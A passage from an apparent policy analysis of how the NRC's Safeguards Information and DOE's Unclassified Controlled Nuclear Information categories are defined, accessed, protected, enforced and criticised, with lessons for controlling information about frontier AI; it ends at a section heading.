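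DOE's internal rules add further conditions. Under the 2010 order, a candidate must be competent in the subject and pass a practical examination. The written appointment must specify which subjects and whose documents the person may review, so an official who reviews security plans may have no authority over a report on high explosives. By 2015, headquarters candidates had to score at least 80 per cent on the examination and take refresher training every two years.

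This training did not stop officials from misunderstanding their role. In its 2007 proposal, DOE reported that the division of work between Controlling Officials and Reviewing Officials had caused confusion for twenty years. Reviewing Officials' most common error was trying to apply the adverse effect test themselves instead of following the guidance. DOE gave no figures and did not report whether they usually controlled too much or too little. An official could mark a harmless page because he imagines an unlikely attack, or release a sensitive one because he cannot think of a use for it.

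It is understandable that officials did this, because the harm test is the reason the category exists and a conscientious reader of a sensitive document will naturally ask what harm it could do. Taking that question away from Reviewing Officials makes decisions more consistent between sites, but it also prevents an official who thinks a guide is too strict from releasing a document on his own judgement. If a guide is unclear or does not cover the subject, he has to refer the document to someone more senior, and under the 2010 order everyone must protect it as UCNI until there is an answer.

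DOE also had trouble with documents that nobody had reviewed yet. It created a "May Contain UCNI" stamp to protect them on their way to a Reviewing Official, but reported "widespread misuse of the stamp" and abolished it in 2008. The NRC refused to create a similar provisional label for SGI in the same year, and DOE's experience suggests that the NRC was right to worry. DOE treats documents that already carry the old stamp as UCNI until someone reviews them. Its replacement label, "Protect as UCNI Pending Review", is only for documents that have to leave the organisation to be reviewed.

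### Documents that are already public

A Reviewing Official must first determine whether the document is "widely disseminated in the public domain". A document meets this test if a person can get it from a government technical information service, a depository library (one that receives government publications for public use), a public library or the open literature, or find it on the internet with ordinary search methods. DOE cannot control such a document as UCNI, no matter how sensitive it is.

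The rule protects the document, not the information in it. If a public report gives the thickness of a wall at Pantex, DOE cannot control that report, but it can control an internal memorandum that gives the same thickness. According to DOE's training, DOE may refuse a public request for a document even if "the exact information" in it is already public.

Such a rule has some justification, because an internal document can confirm that a published figure is correct or collect scattered facts in one place. DOE would also find it difficult to search all published literature for every fact in a document under review. But the rule does not require an official to show that the document under review adds anything to what is already public. Another copy of an easily found fact will often be of little use to an attacker, and withholding it mainly inconveniences honest readers. The baseline in section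 148 helps DOE defend the practice, because the Secretary may assess the danger as though the fact had never been public.

A document can also lose its exemption from control. The 1985 regulation exempted documents that a Reviewing Official found "to have been widely disseminated", and gave sending them to a public or university library as an example. In 2007 DOE wrote that it had never meant to exempt documents that were no longer available. It gave the example of a report sent to a university library in 1960. If nobody can find the report today, there or anywhere else, DOE may control its own copies as UCNI.

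This change probably widened DOE's power, although DOE called it a clarification, because a report sent to a university library closely matches an example of an exempt document in the old text. The change also makes a document's legal status depend on how well libraries look after their collections. A historian who finds the missing report in a box could make it publicly available again, and DOE would then have to stop controlling its own copies.

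One commenter on the 2007 proposal worried that a "highly motivated malefactor" might ask a librarian to help find a report that was once widely available. DOE answered that if anyone can find the report at the library, with or without help, it is public and cannot be UCNI. Another commenter noted that the draft omitted government technical information services and depository libraries, and DOE added them.

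### Information that was once declassified

The third subject area lets DOE control weapon information that the government has already declassified. DOE's lawyers read the Act to mean that the department generally could not classify new information in an area that had been declassified.

Suppose the government declassified the design of an early weapon component in the 1960s, and DOE later concludes that the design would help someone build a crude bomb. The director can apply the adverse effect test and list the design in a guide. Reviewing Officials will then mark DOE's unpublished documents that describe it. The controls don't cover copies still in public libraries, so DOE can limit the spread of the design but cannot make it secret again.

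Unlike classified information, UCNI can be read without a security clearance. Before controlling information as UCNI, DOE must find that its disclosure could do significant harm, a finding that is not needed for Restricted Data. The public-domain rule also bars officials from applying UCNI controls to public documents.

Section 142 of the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, allows the government to restore some information to the Restricted Data category, including certain information on weapon design and on other countries' atomic energy programmes. But the information about other countries had left the category only because the government could protect it adequately as defence information, so it had not become freely available. Section 148, by contrast, applies to information for which all such protection may have ended.

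DOE seems to have used this power sparingly. According to its 2015 training, the UCNI subject areas include only "a small number of facts about nuclear weapons" that were once Restricted Data. Most of the listed subjects concern security, enrichment and the processing of nuclear material.

### Information the government does not control

The first criterion is the most important limit for frontier AI. DOE defines government information as any fact or concept that is "owned by, produced by or for, or otherwise controlled by" the executive branch. In 2008 it added that this includes facts the government gives to other people. A contractor's study of a DOE plant is eligible because the contractor wrote it for the government. A drawing that DOE lends to a private company is also eligible, even while it is in the company's files.

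If a physicist works out a crude weapon design without government help, the design is not government information and so cannot be UCNI, though it might still be Restricted Data.

This limit comes from DOE's regulation, not the statute. Section 148 refers to "unclassified information" about defence programmes, without requiring that it be government information. DOE added that requirement in 1985 and has kept it since. A future Secretary could propose to remove it, but most private work would still fall outside the category because it is unrelated to defence programmes.

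The rule affects few people, judging by DOE's estimate of its cost. In 2008 DOE thought that fewer than five federal bodies had access to UCNI, though each might have contractors or consultants who did too. It expected private organisations that produced UCNI to do so mostly under government contracts, and to charge the government for the cost of complying. Almost everyone who handles UCNI therefore already has some formal relationship with the government.

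Frontier developers do most of their work without such a relationship with the government. If a company measures how much its models speed up research it funds itself, the resulting acceleration metrics are not government information. A rule modelled on UCNI would cover a government laboratory's report on the same models, or tests the company ran for an agency under contract, but not the company's own metrics.

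The outcome is less clear if the company gave its figures to an agency voluntarily. The agency would control its own copy, but DOE's definition depends on who controls the "fact or concept", and the company would still control that. DOE has not defined "otherwise controlled". If the phrase covered submitted figures, the company might need to follow the agency's rules when it discussed its own research. If the phrase did not cover them, the agency would need another legal basis to refuse a FOIA request, such as the exemption for confidential commercial information.

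## Granting access without a security clearance, and penalising leaks

People can read SGI and UCNI without a security clearance, but they must meet other conditions. A reader of SGI normally needs a criminal history check and a finding of trustworthiness, neither of which is required for UCNI. Anyone with routine access to a UCNI document can share it with someone who needs it for government-authorised work and belongs to an eligible group, such as federal employees or emergency responders.

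### Checks on people who read SGI

Section 73.22, which FindLaw publishes in full, sets three conditions for reading SGI under the standard handling rules. A person must:

- have a need to know
- undergo an FBI criminal history check, which requires fingerprints
- be trustworthy and reliable, according to a background check or another method the NRC approves.

Blue Energy is a recent example of a company applying these conditions. In 2025 it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it intended to apply for a construction permit. Designers of new nuclear plants must assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant, and the NRC gives them detailed aircraft figures, which it treats as SGI. The NRC's order *In the Matter of Blue Energy, Inc* (2026) set the terms on which the company could have those figures.

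Blue Energy had 20 days to nominate a "reviewing official" and submit that person's fingerprints. Unlike DOE's Reviewing Officials, who judge what a document contains, this official decides who may read SGI. He must need the SGI for his own work. NRC staff review his FBI record and decide whether he may have access. If they approve him, he alone decides who else at the company may have access, and he cannot appoint a second official.

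The company sends each candidate's fingerprints to the NRC and receives a summary of the candidate's criminal history in federal records since the age of 18. The official must consider whether the candidate concealed anything, whether the record contains a pattern of behaviour that could recur, and whether recent behaviour casts doubt on the candidate. The official must also write down the reasons for every decision. The company keeps the criminal history records for three years, and NRC inspectors may examine them.

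Under this system, the NRC vets one person at each company and relies on that person to vet the others. This saves the agency much effort, but it leaves most decisions to an employee of a company that wants its staff to start work. The main safeguard is that the reasons for each decision are written down, so an inspector can check it later.

A candidate may see his FBI record before the company refuses him, and has at least 10 days to start a challenge if it contains a mistake. He cannot read Safeguards Information in the meantime. If the company still refuses him, it must give him its documented reasons. The order provides an appeal only for people nominated as reviewing officials, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) itself has refused. They have 20 days to appeal to a more senior NRC official, who must make a final decision within 60 days. If the NRC has any doubt about a nominee,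 it denies access.

People don't have to be US citizens to get access to SGI. An FBI check may reveal little about a foreigner, an American living abroad or someone under 18, so Blue Energy would have to take extra steps before giving such a person access. These include an equivalent criminal check by a local, state or foreign government agency and a deeper background check covering employment and credit history. The NRC must approve the extra steps in writing.

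### Fingerprinting and the Energy Policy Act of 2005

Until 2005 the NRC could require fingerprints only from people who wanted SGI from a company that ran a power reactor or had applied to run one. When it issued SGI orders in 2003 to firms that make or first distribute items containing radioactive material, it could not make them fingerprint their staff. Its draft rule of February 2005 proposed different background checks for SGI and for SGI under Modified Handling, both because of these limits on its legal authority and because of the danger of a leak.

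The Energy Policy Act, which became law on 8 August 2005, removed this limit. In its 2006 proposal to amend the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC explained that it could now require fingerprinting by anyone who had an NRC licence or certificate, had applied for one, or had notified it in writing that they intended to apply. Blue Energy is in the last group. Congress thus allowed the NRC to impose checks before a company had a licence to lose, when designers first need security information.

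The wider requirement would also have caught people whom the NRC did not want to delay. Police officers might need a plant's security details during an attack, and they could hardly wait for the FBI to process their fingerprints. Congress had kept the NRC's power to make exemptions by rule, and the agency used it in June 2006. According to the Blue Energy order, the exempt groups include:

- federal, state and local law enforcement personnel
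- state inspectors who carry out security inspections for the NRC
- members of Congress
- certain congressional staff whom the government has already fingerprinted for an earlier check
- representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency and of certain foreign governments.

Section 73.22 exempts these people from the background check as well as the criminal history check, but they still need a reason to see the information. The NRC justified the exemptions on the grounds that checks would interrupt inspections and oversight, slow communication with emergency services, and strain its relations with foreign regulators.

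Others can skip the fingerprinting because the government has already done it. They qualify if they can document an active federal security clearance or a favourable government criminal history check from the last five years.

### Access in a licensing hearing

Suppose a citizens' group opposes a reactor licence because it thinks the plant's guards could not repel an attack. Its lawyer and its security expert want to read the guard-response plan. Unless they are exempt, each must meet the same three conditions as a plant employee.

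Section 73.22 sets out who decides whether people in a hearing need to know. Whoever wrote the document, in this case the company, decides on the group's request unless NRC staff also have the document, in which case the staff decide. The staff would probably usually decide on requests for security plans, since applicants submit their plans to the agency. If the group disputes the answer, the presiding officer of the hearing decides whether its lawyer and expert meet the NRC's definition of need to know.

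The right to go to the presiding officer is important because the company that the group is opposing may make the first decision. Even so, the group will find it difficult to explain why it needs particular details when it hasn't seen the document that contains them.

Under section 73.22, the presiding officer can rule only on need to know. An expert who fails the background check has to use the NRC's separate hearing procedures in 10 CFR Part 2. One stated purpose of the 2006 Code of Federal Regulations proposal was to make appeal procedures clearer for people in hearings.

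Lack of time may soon become a larger obstacle. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new hearing rules that will apply to cases the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. Complex cases, including most applications to build reactors, will usually follow an 18-month schedule, and simpler ones often a 12-month schedule, with strict deadlines for presiding officers. A lawyer who waits months for a background check and a ruling on need to know may have little time left to use the plan. The NRC did drop a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers, which should help groups that cannot afford a lawyer.

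### How people with UCNI admit others

Under DOE's 2008 rule in the Federal Register, the Reviewing Official who finds UCNI in a document becomes the document's first "Authorized Individual", meaning a person with routine access. An Authorized Individual may give the document to anyone who belongs to an eligible group and needs it for official duties or other government-authorised activities. The recipient then becomes an Authorized Individual and may share it under the same conditions.

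For example, a Reviewing Official at the Pantex weapons plant could give a building layout to the site's emergency manager, who could give it to the chief of a nearby fire brigade, who could give it to her crew. The rule does not require fingerprints or DOE's approval at any step. Whoever gives the document to someone outside DOE and its contractors must explain how to protect it and any limits on sharing it further.

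| Group | US citizens | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employees and members of the armed forces | Eligible | Eligible |
| Employees and representatives of state, local and tribal governments | Eligible | Eligible |
| Members of emergency response organisations | Eligible | Eligible only while responding to an emergency |
| Employees of government contractors, and government consultants | Eligible, including those who need UCNI to bid for a contract | Eligible, with no provision for bidders |
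| Members of DOE advisory committees | Eligible | Eligible |
| Members of bodies that have a formal agreement with the government, such as a research partnership | Eligible | Eligible |
| Members of Congress and their staff; state governors and their representatives | Eligible | Not listed |

A non-citizen outside these groups can also have routine access if a senior DOE official has approved the activity that requires the information. The Secretary of Energy may impose extra controls on access by any non-citizen. Otherwise the rule treats non-citizens much like citizens, which is striking, given that the information could help someone build a nuclear weapon. DOE seems to have reasoned that an employer or a formal agreement provides enough assurance about most people.

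The system is fast because a reader does not have to wait for a distant office, and the person who makes the decision usually knows why the other person needs the document. But the access rules do not require anyone to keep a list of readers, so DOE might not know who has seen a document after several people have passed it on. The rule also depends on every reader to judge need to know sensibly, although only Reviewing Officials must take a test.

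### Limited access on written request

Someone who does not qualify for routine access, such as a historian or a journalist, may ask DOE for limited access to specific UCNI. The request goes to the senior official responsible for the information, either in DOE or in the National Nuclear Security Administration. The applicant must give:

- name, address, date and place of birth, and citizenship
- a description of the information
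- the purpose for which he needs it
- a signed statement that he will follow the rules and understands the penalties.

The official considers how sensitive the information is and how likely the applicant is to pass it to unauthorised people or use it illegally. Within 30 days, DOE must grant the request, refuse it, or give a date by which it will decide. A successful applicant may not share the information with anyone.

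All three criteria concern risk. The Federal Register text does not require the official to consider whether the applicant's work would benefit the public, even though the applicant has to explain its purpose. Two equally trustworthy historians therefore have the same claim to access, even if one has a much better project. Section 1017.21 also provides no appeal against a refusal, and a reply that only sets a later date meets the deadline.

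Limited access would suit an outside expert who needed to study a document and report conclusions without revealing its contents, but it would be of little use to a journalist who wanted to publish what he read. Section 73.22 provides no equivalent route to SGI for an ordinary member of the public, except that the NRC may authorise departures from the normal conditions.

### The comparison with a clearance

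The NRC has two security clearances, called Q and L. For both, the government investigates the person and decides whether to grant the clearance. For SGI, the government supplies the person's criminal record and, at a company such as Blue Energy, leaves most access decisions to the company's reviewing official. For routine access to UCNI, the government neither investigates the person nor decides each case.

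A clearance takes more work per person than access to SGI, because investigators have to verify the person's history and may interview people who know him, whereas the SGI process starts with a search of existing records. The fee for an SGI fingerprint check is the FBI's charge plus an NRC handling charge, and it covers one resubmission if the FBI cannot read the prints. The company also pays for its own background check of the person. Routine access to UCNI has no fee and can take no longer than a conversation.

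The fixed periods in the SGI process apply mainly when there is a problem, such as a refusal. A nominated reviewing official who appeals on the last permitted day might wait 80 days from the refusal for a final answer. The order sets no deadline for the company's ordinary decisions, so how long people wait for access could depend on how well the company is organised.

### Storing and sending the documents

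The Nuclear Regulatory Commission states in its guide to information security that the protection of SGI more closely resembles that of Confidential information, the lowest classified level, than that of other sensitive unclassified information. DOE took a different view of UCNI in 2008. It wrote that companies would protect UCNI much as they protect their own trade secrets or their employees' personal details, at negligible extra cost. The two sets of rules bear out these descriptions:

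| | SGI (standard handling) | UCNI |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Locked security container that does not identify its contents | Locked desk drawer or file cabinet; in a secured area, any storage that prevents accidental access |
| Marking | Top and bottom of every page | Front, back of the last page, and bottom of interior pages with text, or only those that contain UCNI |
| Post | Two sealed envelopes, with the SGI label on the inner one only | One opaque envelope marked for the addressee only |
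| Telephone and email | Equipment or encryption that the NRC has approved, except in emergencies | Encryption that meets federal standards |
| Computers | Stand-alone machines, unless the NRC approves another system | Any system that follows federal security guidance or is certified for classified information |
| Copying | As few copies as necessary, on equipment checked for stored images and network connections | As few copies as necessary |
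| Destruction | Any method that prevents the public from reconstructing the document | Cross-cut shredding or a comparable method |

Safeguards Information (SGI) is treated most like classified information when it is stored, posted or processed on a computer. It is posted in two envelopes, as classified documents usually are. The outer envelope must carry no sign of what is inside, so a postal worker has no reason to steal it. A computer used for SGI but kept outside a security container must start from a removable disk, which staff lock away after use. The lock's combination is restricted to people who need it and are allowed to read SGI.

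Otherwise, the rules for SGI are quite ordinary. A company can send it by first-class post or tracked commercial courier, and readers may copy it without asking the author. They can destroy it with a shredder that cuts strips a quarter of an inch wide, provided they mix several pages together. The UCNI rule is more exact and also limits the shredded pieces to two inches in length.

The harm tests for the two categories are similar, so they do not explain these differences. An employee may keep former Restricted Data about a weapon component in a locked desk drawer, while a civilian reactor's patrol schedule has to go in a security container. Part of the reason is that much UCNI is kept on guarded government sites, but DOE's rule also permits the desk drawer elsewhere. The two agencies probably just made different judgements about how much protection was enough.

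The looser telephone and computer rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026 would bring SGI closer to UCNI. Draft guidance would tell people to take calls where only authorised people can hear, and to switch off recording and automatic transcription. Switching these off guards against a participant's own software keeping an unprotected copy, which encryption cannot prevent.

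### Fines for leaks and careless handling

Both agencies can fine people who break these rules, including people who have no licence or contract. For SGI, section 147 applies civil penalties to "any person, whether or not a licensee". Former employees and anyone else who has had access must keep protecting the information. DOE's rule covers everyone who has or had authorised access to UCNI, and anyone who gains or tries to gain unauthorised access. It defines unauthorised dissemination as an "intentional or negligent transfer", so an employee who emails a document to the wrong person can be liable without meaning to leak it.

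The maximum fines have risen with inflation:

| Violation | Maximum civil fine |
|---|---|
| SGI rules | $372,240 per violation, per day |
| UCNI rules | $337,966 per violation |
| DOE's rules on classified information | $187,668 per violation |

The SGI figure comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) and applies to violations of the Atomic Energy Act generally. The other two come from the Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024), which set the amounts for 2025. Those amounts should still apply in October 2026, because in April the White House budget office told all executive agencies to cancel the 2026 increase. A government shutdown had left a gap in the inflation data the formula uses.

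The maximum civil fine for UCNI was $100,000 in the 2008 rule and is now nearly twice DOE's maximum for classified information, even though classified information is supposed to be more dangerous. The fine for classified information applies only to those with a contract or agreement with DOE. But leakers of classified information can also be prosecuted under the espionage laws, so the smaller fine does not mean that the law treats them more leniently.

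The maximum fine for an SGI violation rises with each day it continues. If a company left a security plan on an unprotected network for 30 days, and the NRC counted it as one continuing violation, the maximum would be about $11.2 million. The UCNI rule gives no daily rate. These maximums are not evidence of how often either agency fines anyone or how large a typical fine is.

### Compliance orders and hearings

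DOE can also act before anyone has broken a rule. If a person's conduct creates a risk that UCNI will leak, the Secretary may issue a compliance order requiring the person to correct it. The person has 15 days to appeal. If the person disobeys the order, DOE can impose a fine as though the regulation had been broken. For example, if a contractor stores UCNI in locked cabinets, as the rule requires, but dozens of people have keys, DOE could order the contractor to change the locks without first proving a violation.

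To impose a fine, DOE must go through several steps, which the Federal Register rule sets out:

1. DOE sends a preliminary notice that describes the alleged violation and the proposed fine.
2. The person has 30 days to reply. If he does not, the notice becomes final and he loses the right to appeal.
3. If he replies, DOE decides whether he broke the rules and may issue a final notice.
4. He then has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within the executive branch but hears evidence much as a court does.
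5. The judge's decision becomes final after 30 days unless the Secretary chooses to review it.

At the hearing, DOE must prove that the violation more likely than not occurred. One commenter wanted a stricter standard, "clear and convincing evidence", but DOE kept the lower one because most civil cases in the United States use it. The judge may hear in private any evidence that contains UCNI, so a person can use the document itself in his defence. When setting the penalty, the judge must consider the seriousness of the violation, the person's blame, previous record and ability to pay, and the effect on his business.

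The same commenter asked for a chance to discuss a case before it reached a hearing. DOE responded by adding an informal conference, which it can compel people to attend. The conference may settle small cases cheaply, but it is normally closed to the public and has no transcript, so outsiders cannot tell from it how strictly DOE enforces the rules.

### Criminal liability

Wilful violation of the SGI rules is a felony under section 223 of the Atomic Energy Act. The same section applies to UCNI, and DOE must refer a possible crime to the Attorney General, who decides whether to prosecute. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or twenty if the offender intended to injure the United States or give a foreign country an advantage.

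Section 223 therefore treats careless employees, deliberate leakers and spies differently. If a worker forgets to lock a cabinet, his employer might have to pay a fine, but a court could imprison him only if prosecutors proved that he acted wilfully.

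## Overuse, and the checks meant to prevent it

The penalties for leaks give cautious employees a reason to mark a document as SGI or UCNI when in doubt. Several rules are meant to counter this by forbidding marking for certain reasons, requiring agencies to report what they have done, and letting courts overrule the agencies. These checks did not stop UCNI from expanding in about ten years from the layouts and alarms of weapons plants to cover the technology for making weapon material.

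### The checks

DOE's rules have banned the use of UCNI to hide mistakes since 1985. The version that DOE published in the Federal Register in 2007 forbids officials to identify information as UCNI in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error
- prevent embarrassment to a person or organisation
- restrain competition
- prevent or delay the release of information that does not properly qualify as UCNI.

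The ban depends on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove. Suppose a contractor at a weapons plant leaves an alarm broken for a year, and an inspector's report describes the fault. The report embarrasses the contractor but could also help a thief. If DOE's guidance lists alarm faults as UCNI, a Reviewing Official who marks the report is only following the guidance, even if the marking also spares the contractor embarrassment. The ban works better against someone who marks a document that no guidance covers. That document was never UCNI, and the ban makes deliberately mismarking it a violation rather than just an error.

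An explicit ban of this kind seems to have applied to UCNI before it applied to Restricted Data, which includes some of DOE's most closely guarded secrets. In 1995 the National Academies committee was still recommending that DOE prohibit abuses in classifying Restricted Data.

A second official checks some UCNI decisions. When someone requests a document under FOIA, a DOE "Denying Official" decides whether to refuse. The 2007 text requires this person to check that the Reviewing Official interpreted and applied the guidance correctly. This should catch careless marking, but only in documents that somebody requests. It does not test the guidance, so if a guide lists too much, both officials can follow it correctly and still withhold a harmless document.

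Either official may decide that a marked document no longer contains UCNI. The official then crosses out the old markings and has the document stamped "Does Not Contain UCNI". If another DOE office or another agency is responsible for the information, the official must consult that office or agency first, and the Secretary of Energy settles any disagreement. The rules set no deadline for reviewing marked documents.

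The National Academies committee recommended that each classified document carry a schedule for review, that its author mark which portions were classified, and that the person classifying it cite the relevant paragraphs of the guide. UCNI markings cite the guidance but give no review date, and SGI markings include neither a citation nor a review date.

DOE must also issue a quarterly report, which anyone may request. For each kind of information that DOE has newly determined to be UCNI, the report must explain how the information meets the criteria and why DOE is protecting only the minimum necessary. Because the reports cover kinds of information rather than individual documents, one might show that DOE had added a step in plutonium processing to its list, but not how many documents officials then marked. The National Academies committee wrote in its 1995 review for the National Research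 Council that, even with these explanations, the reports gave little insight into the reasons for DOE's decisions.

The NRC's duty to report to Congress on SGI every quarter ended on 15 May 2000, according to a note in the U.S. Code. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC extended SGI to new companies and new kinds of information, without having to report regularly to Congress on how it used the wider category.

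Congress still receives a report on each new SGI regulation or order, and the U.S. Code requires the report to include alternatives. But the NRC has to write the report when it issues the regulation or order, before anyone has applied it, so the report cannot show whether companies mark too much information as SGI.

Someone can sue if an agency refuses their request. Under the U.S. Code, courts review UCNI decisions by the same FOIA procedures as SGI decisions. The judge decides the question afresh, may read the disputed document in private, and requires the agency to justify withholding it. In 1995, the National Academies committee wanted Congress's commission on government secrecy, or a similar body, to consider legislation to make court review of Restricted Data meaningful, which suggests that such review was weaker then.

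A judge may still find it hard to disagree with the agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well DOE classified documents. It did not recheck the decisions themselves because it could not find the necessary expertise in nuclear weapons outside DOE (*Managing Sensitive Information*, 2006). A judge deciding whether a report on plutonium processing would help someone build a bomb faces the same difficulty. Police response times are easier to understand, but the NRC won completely in the 1981 case about those too. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, and a plaintiff has to know enough about a record to ask for it.

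### How "design" came to include technology

Section 148 covers, among other subjects, the design of production and utilisation facilities. The National Academies committee pointed out that this phrase could mean only the details of existing plants, which would help someone attack one, or could also include general technical knowledge, which would help a foreign country build its own.

DOE adopted the wider meaning in 1988, three years after it issued the UCNI regulation. It divided design information into two types. "Security-related design information" meant details that would help a thief or saboteur attack an existing DOE facility. "Technological design information" meant information that could help someone build plants to produce and prepare nuclear material for weapons, and that did not depend on the details of any existing facility. Under this division, a floor plan showing a plutonium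 vault would be security-related, while a description of an efficient way to purify plutonium would be technological.

Section 148 requires DOE to let the public comment on its UCNI regulations, but this interpretation was not in the regulation. The National Academies committee cited a September 1994 personal communication from a DOE official as its source. It recommended that DOE put such critical interpretations into an updated regulation if it planned to keep using UCNI to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. DOE did something similar twenty years after the change, when its 2008 regulation defined separate terms for sensitive technology and sensitive security details.

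Iraq gave DOE a stronger reason to worry about technology. In 1991 international inspectors found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with huge magnets, a method based on an American design from the 1940s that the nuclear powers had long considered obsolete. Information that was no longer of much use to the United States could evidently still help a country seeking its first bomb.

DOE began reviewing its secrecy policies in March 1990. Meridian Corporation, a contractor, completed the review in July 1992 after more than 200 interviews, and DOE released it in 1993 as the *Classification Policy Study*. According to the study, DOE was considering UCNI controls for plutonium processing, several methods of isotope separation, and the use of high explosives in nuclear weapons. By 1995 the National Academies committee was describing UCNI as a control on a broad range of dual-use technology,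 which has both military and civilian uses.

Meridian acknowledged that section 148 was not directed primarily at the spread of nuclear weapons, and so covered security information more clearly than technology. It also found the law's description of the relevant activities and facilities imprecise, which made it harder for DOE to write guidance. Meridian proposed asking Congress to amend section 148 so that DOE could control the technology more effectively, which would have changed the law to fit the practice.

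The harm test raised a similar problem. It refers to the "illegal production of nuclear weapons", and the National Academies committee doubted that this clearly applied to a foreign government, or even to a private group outside the United States. DOE had already interpreted "illegal" in its 1993 guidelines to include breaches of international law. A 1994 draft DOE study proposed that Congress delete the word, which is still in the Act. The proposal suggests that DOE was not sure its interpretation would hold.

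DOE also interpreted "facilities" broadly. The committee thought that the statutory terms did not clearly cover plants that make, assemble or store nuclear weapons, although these were the facilities of greatest concern by 1995. DOE applied UCNI to them anyway, arguing that Congress had intended section 148 to cover information related to nuclear weapons. This is plausible, since the section expressly covers some weapon designs, and it would be odd to protect information about a reactor's alarms but not about those of a plant that stores warheads. Even so, DOE was considering a recommendation to amend the Act to make this coverage clear.

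The Department of Energy partly retreated in 2007, when it proposed the definitions that exclude the Kansas City Plant and the waste repositories. Its Federal Register proposal also deleted a clause that treated safeguarding defence facilities as a defence programme even if no nuclear material was involved. It narrowed the Secretary's power to add substances to the definition of "nuclear material", so that being a hazardous contaminant would no longer qualify a substance unless it was also radioactive.

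DOE may have applied the UCNI label to technology because it had no better tool. It had another label, Export Controlled Information, for unclassified technology that a private company would need a licence to export. But DOE's lawyers thought the department had no statutory authority to control such information, so its guidelines were voluntary. DOE could already withhold UCNI from FOIA requesters, but it lacked that authority for Export Controlled Information. According to the department's 1992 study, congressional committees and auditors had twice recommended that DOE obtain it.

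The export label also kept information from American companies and researchers, although DOE meant to deny it only to foreigners. DOE made the documents unavailable to everyone through the government's technical information service. The Department of Defense, by contrast, let American companies see its export-controlled documents if they certified that they would follow the rules, and relied mainly on the threat of cutting off those that did not.

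Cleaning up old weapons plants created another use for such controls, because a plant's waste can reveal what its weapons contain. When traces of mercury-thallium turned up downstream of DOE's Kansas City facility, even the connection between that material and nuclear weapons was classified. DOE eventually declassified both the connection and the quantities. Meridian suggested that DOE might do the same for all its waste, but said it could treat the most sensitive details as UCNI or Official Use Only. Those details would then have been available to state regulators but not to people living near the waste.

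Anyone drafting an AI category should expect similar pressure on words like "design" and "security" that can describe both a company's premises and its technology.

### Whether DOE needed the category at all

Several interest groups told Meridian that UCNI existed mainly to frustrate FOIA requests. They also called it vague and open to misuse, as did many people within DOE and some congressional staff. Many researchers objected to the idea of "sensitive unclassified" information, which they considered a contradiction in terms. They argued that the government should classify anything truly sensitive.

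Meridian had some sympathy with them. It thought the burden of a control should be proportional to the sensitivity of the information, and that some people might have protected UCNI so zealously that it began to look like another kind of classified information. But it did not want to classify everything sensitive, because UCNI allowed DOE to share information with private companies. It also pointed out that databases of unclassified American research were of great interest to Iraq, Iran and Pakistan, among others.

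The National Academies committee concluded that it had received no "persuasive justification for the retention of UCNI". It reported critics' complaints that UCNI obstructed the flow of information without clearly doing much to stop proliferation, added cost and bureaucracy, and took resources away from protecting more important secrets.

Part of the trouble was that UCNI was supposed to be less sensitive than classified information, but its legal test did not make it so. The committee compared the test with the definition of Confidential information. DOE's internal reviewers later compared it with the definition of Secret, the next level up, in the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997). All three definitions ask what harm disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause:

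| Category | Harm required |
|---|---|
| UCNI | "Significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on the common defence and security, through a significantly higher likelihood of the named acts |
| Confidential | "Damage" to national security |
| Secret | "Serious damage" to national security |

Under these definitions, information harmful enough to be UCNI could often be classified, though not always, because something can endanger public health without damaging national security. DOE's order told officials not to use UCNI where classification was appropriate. If they had applied the order and the definitions literally, they might have found little weapons information that belonged in UCNI.

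DOE replied that UCNI allowed wider sharing than classification would. In its 1994 study, DOE argued that if classification were the only way to protect sensitive information, it would overprotect much of that information and deny it to people with a legitimate need. Police officers and firefighters are the clearest example. The committee did not dispute that they needed building layouts, but it asked DOE to evaluate the costs and feasibility of either treating facility security information as a special category of national security information or leaving it unclassified with no special controls.

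Neither alternative was clearly better than UCNI. A special classified category would have helped only if its rules gave firefighters access without full clearances, which would have made it similar to UCNI. If all special controls had been removed, DOE would have had to find another FOIA exemption each time a member of the public asked for a layout. Still, the committee was right that DOE should have done the calculation, because the case for the category depended entirely on it.

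DOE also argued that information varies in sensitivity, and that an "all-or-nothing" system would force it either to withhold information entirely or to publish it. Under UCNI, it could, for example, give a company moderately sensitive technology to develop commercially while keeping it from the general public. The committee answered that DOE's own order prevented this, because officials could not move information directly from Restricted Data to UCNI. They had to declassify it first, and could apply UCNI controls only if later events made it sensitive again. The same rule would have been an obstacle to Meridian's idea for waste.

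This is a weak objection to the principle of a middle category, because DOE might have solved the problem by rewriting its order, as the committee acknowledged. The committee's more serious reason to resist intermediate levels of control was that it wanted "high fences around narrow areas", meaning very strict security for a few subjects and less or none for the others. Each additional category gives officials something else to guard, and makes it easier to put a mild restriction on information they would otherwise have released.

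Another argument for UCNI was that it might protect subjects that DOE had declassified and, in its lawyers' view, could not classify again. Meridian's example was a breakthrough that made it easier, cheaper and safer to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. UCNI might offer some protection if the discovery was related to defence programmes. The committee thought UCNI far too weak for highly sensitive information. It told DOE to reconsider its lawyers' interpretation and, if that did not help, to ask Congress for the power to reclassify.

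Meridian also favoured a power to reclassify. It expected that DOE would then need UCNI's provision on declassified weapon information only in exceptional cases. That provision was the most controversial part of the category, but DOE had used it the least.

The committee recommended that the congressional commission on government secrecy or another suitable body thoroughly re-examine UCNI, but it did not call for abolishing the category. It said that if DOE wanted to keep UCNI, the department should publish a clear account of the category's purpose and how the alternatives compared. The committee thought that even a diligent outsider could hardly learn this from the available documents, and it called the two DOE studies it had received "far too cursory" to allow an informed judgement.

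Even experts gave conflicting accounts of who could read UCNI. The committee wrote that DOE could share it only with US citizens. Two years later, DOE's reviewers wrote that non-citizens working for a government subcontractor could have it to prepare a contract bid.

### The proposal to limit UCNI to security

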